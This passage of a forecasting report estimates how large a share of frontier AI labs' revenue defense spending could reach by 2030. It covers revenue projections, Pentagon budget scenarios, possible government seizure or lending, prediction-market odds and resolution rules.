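The Goldman figures come from Stanciuc's *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026), which gives the yearly path. Goldman was helping to sell Anthropic's shares at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Steady growth between its 2027 and 2029 figures would put Anthropic's 2028 revenue at about $245 billion, a quarter more than Anthropic's own forecast, as reported in Wang's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026).

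Rolfes calculated in June that investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion were counting on $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. The public offering valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, which would imply roughly $500 billion to $650 billion of revenue that year with the same profit margins. Stanciuc also reports that the research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic could be worth as little as $144 billion.

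The OpenAI forecast from 2025 shows that skeptics can be wrong too. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called the forecast "fantasy" because OpenAI had earned less than $4 billion in 2024 and would have to double its revenue every year for five years. At that pace, OpenAI would have earned about $16 billion in 2026, but by September its run rate was three times that. Its revenue for the year will be lower than the run rate, though still well above $16 billion.

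The newest OpenAI figure is weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) notes that the $105 billion could be a full year's revenue or a run rate. Dina reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026. That now looks unlikely because its sales grew so little from September to November.

The Pentagon's side of the 2030 forecast uses the same chain. A White House chart implies defense spending of about $1.33 trillion that year, and the other fractions change as follows:

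| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense request | $1.33 trillion | $1.33 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| Fraction that Congress appropriates | 75% | 87% | 100% |
| Fraction obligated within a year | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Fraction to AI vendors | 0.75% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Fraction of that to one lab | 0.2% | 4.6% | 27% |
| Defense revenue for one lab | $7 million | $640 million | $12.6 billion |

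The middle case assumes that the AI vendors' budget share grows 20% a year from today's 0.75%, and that one lab gets the same fraction of the AI money as in the high case for 2027. The high case starts from today's highest budget share and adds the full requests for the "AI Arsenal" data centers and the Pentagon's drone office, each spread over five years. It gives one lab 27% of the AI money, the fraction that Palantir receives in today's high estimate.

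These are the resulting defense shares of a lab's revenue:

| Defense revenue | Other revenue $150 billion | Other revenue $300 billion | Other revenue $685 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, $7 million | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| Middle, $640 million | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| High, $12.6 billion | 7.7% | 4.0% | 1.8% |

Defense stays below 10% of revenue in every combination, even though the high case would give one lab more than three times what Palantir now earns from the whole US government. The high case also requires four favorable outcomes at once, so it is much less likely than any one of them. But if Anthropic's other revenue stayed at today's $68 billion until 2030, $12.6 billion from defense would be 16% of its revenue.

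### What if sales or private capital collapse?

A lab's sales can fall much more easily than its bills. In an April note, Rolfes (2026) counted more than $1.15 trillion in OpenAI's commitments to buy computing and related infrastructure. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, which exceeded projections at the time for OpenAI's net revenue that year. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $110 billion a year, more than its current revenue run rate. Goldman doesn't expect Anthropic to generate more cash than it spends until 2030. A few years of weak sales or nervous investors could therefore leave either company looking for a customer whose spending doesn't depend on markets.

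But non-defense sales would have to fall to nine times defense revenue for defense to reach 10% of the total. In the middle case for fiscal 2027, defense revenue is $120 million, so Anthropic's other sales would have to fall 98%, from $68 billion to $1.1 billion. In the high case, they would have to fall 90%.

A lab that lost so many customers would probably not survive as an independent company. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft bought it, its military sales would become a tiny part of the buyer's revenue. If it shrank instead, it might be unable to train frontier models.

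If private capital collapsed but sales did not, the effect would be even smaller, because defense's share of financing would rise only to its share of revenue, which is now under 1%. Capital also looks plentiful for Anthropic at the moment, since it sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it first offered.

Government money could replace private capital if politicians decided to rescue a lab. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn them into national laboratories that serve the public interest under democratic control. Civilian agencies could easily fund such laboratories, in which case most of their money would come from the government but not from the military.

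### What if the government commandeers a lab?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other orders. In a war with China, the government might order a lab to reserve half its computing capacity for the military.

A shortage of computing would lower the threshold. The formula assumes that a lab can add defense sales without losing other customers, but a lab that is short of computing has to turn some away. If Anthropic's total sales stayed at $68 billion and the military bought half, defense would reach 50% of revenue at $34 billion a year, instead of the $68 billion the formula gives.

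The government would still need to find the $34 billion, because an order under the act doesn't appropriate money. That is about half of the Pentagon's stalled supplemental request for the Iran war, though Congress might move faster in a war with China. The Pentagon could also avoid much of the cost by negotiating lower prices, but that would reduce the lab's defense revenue too.

The government could also take control of a lab outright. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains how this might cost surprisingly little. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Buying a majority of an ordinary company's shares would cost about half of its market value.

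However, Anthropic separates control from ownership. Its main investors hold shares that carry nearly all of its economic value. A trust holds a special class of stock that elects most of the board, and a company run by the founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' share carries any claim to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Porcaro suggests that a court might value these controlling shares far below $1.4 trillion.

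Porcaro also lists obstacles. Shareholders would sue, courts might be skeptical of such a new approach, and engineers could leave. A president who acted without Congress might lose in court, as Harry Truman did after he seized steel mills in 1952. Courts are already divided over a much milder measure, the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

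The bigger weakness for this forecast is that a government can control a lab without buying much from it. The lab could keep selling to banks and software companies, and its defense share of revenue might stay below 1%. The share would rise only if the government redirected the lab's computing to military work or drove its other customers away.

Government stakes in the labs also might not help finance them. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which would make the government an owner without giving the lab any money.

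### What if the government lends money or buys computing?

Lending is probably the quickest way for defense money to become a large part of a lab's financing. When a federal agency lends money, its budget generally has to cover only the expected losses. The $20 billion requested for the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital could therefore support $200 billion in loans if, for example, the government expected to lose 10% of what it lent. If the Pentagon had lent all of that to Anthropic in 2026, it would have supplied 43% of the money the company took in.

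That example assumes that one company gets everything, which is very unlikely. The office supports many industries, and Congress would probably object to lending that much to a company worth more than $1 trillion. The labs also have other lenders and investors. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which make or design chips and benefit when Anthropic buys more of them. The government would have to offer better terms than these suppliers.

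Buying computing is a more natural role for the Pentagon, though most of the money would go to chip makers and builders. SpaceX is a possible exception because it owns both a frontier lab, xAI, and very large data centers. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use one of these data centers under a contract that runs to May 2029. If the Pentagon rented the same amount of computing at the same price, it would pay $15 billion a year. Government customers would then provide about 39% of SpaceX's revenue, assuming Anthropic kept paying its rent and SpaceX's other sales stayed at their 2025 level.

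Most of that 39% would come from renting out computers and launching rockets. A forecast about AI labs should therefore use only SpaceX's AI revenue. The Pentagon would also need the funding, but the Senate's draft provides less than a fifth of what the administration requested for the AI Arsenal.

### Smaller and national labs

Defense can dominate a small lab's revenue much more easily. Rolfes put xAI's run rate at $3.2 billion in June. For a separate company of that size, defense would make up 10% of revenue if it added $360 million, 25% if it added $1.1 billion and half if it added $3.2 billion. The middle case for 2030, $640 million, would make the defense share 17%. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no revenue, so its first defense contract could briefly make up all of its sales.

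Governments outside the United States may also want a lab they can control. The French lab Mistral already has an agreement with France's armed forces. If a European lab had $1 billion in commercial sales, its government could match that with less than 1% of a defense budget the size of Germany's. France or Germany might be willing to pay that to avoid depending on American companies, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a government and its AI supplier can fall out.

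A lab that relied mainly on one European military could provide useful, secure models, but it probably couldn't afford to compete with the largest American labs. OpenAI's payments to Oracle alone will be about half as large as Germany's entire 2026 defense budget. As AI becomes more expensive to develop, the labs whose financing defense could most easily dominate may no longer be at the frontier.

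Investors may also avoid a lab that relies heavily on the military. Axios notes that venture capitalists used to avoid most startups with close government ties because politics and procurement were too unpredictable. Many have changed their minds in recent years, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives them a reason to reconsider.

### What prediction markets say

In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of a US AI company or project before 2029. Octagon AI, a service that analyzes prediction markets, reported a market price of 40% for a takeover before 2030. The price had moved between 34% and 43%.

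The markets' forecasts may differ because they cover different periods and because the Metaculus question opened in June 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Both questions are much broader than the one here, since taking over a small startup or a single project could count.

Even so, we can use the 40% figure to make a rough estimate for the two largest independent labs. Suppose a quarter of takeovers would involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and the defense budget would pay for at least half of the lab's work in a fifth of those cases. The chance of a takeover that leads to a defense share of at least 50% would then be 40% × 25% × 20%, or 2%. Using Metaculus's 20% instead of the 40% would make it 1%. The 25% and 20% shares are guesses, and doubling both would quadruple the result.

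### Probability estimates for 2030

The ranges below are this report's own estimates of the chance that a lab's defense share reaches each level in at least one fiscal year ending between January 2027 and December 2030.

| Defense share of revenue | Anthropic or OpenAI | Any frontier lab with at least $1 billion of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 4% to 9% | 10% to 20% |
| At least 25% | 2% to 5% | 5% to 10% |
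| At least 50% | 1% to 3% | 2% to 6% |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, most of the chance of reaching 50% comes from a government takeover, and a little comes from a war or a commercial collapse. Reaching 10% is more likely because weak commercial growth combined with very large military orders could also be enough. The second column is higher mainly because of xAI and national labs such as Mistral. Counting new capital as well as revenue would probably leave the first column about the same, since selling stock to private investors would lower the defense share and government loans would raise it.

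Forecasters can settle these questions on June 30, 2031, using the following rules:

- **Defense revenue** is money a lab earns from any country's armed forces, or from any program in the US national defense budget. That budget includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy, which might run a nationalized lab. Sales through contractors and cloud providers count if a company filing, court record or government document gives the amount.
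- **Frontier labs** are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, plus any successor companies. Any other company counts if it has trained one of the ten most capable general-purpose models available in the year in question.
- **Revenue** means the whole company's revenue, except that a lab owned by a larger company counts only its AI sales. Rockets, satellites and advertising don't count.
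- **Evidence** should come from audited accounts where they exist. If Anthropic reports no customer above 10% of revenue, counting the federal government as one customer, the answer at every level is "no" unless another document shows enough sales to foreign militaries or through resellers.
- **Missing data** counts as "no". This slightly favors low forecasts, because private and Chinese labs may never publish their defense revenue.
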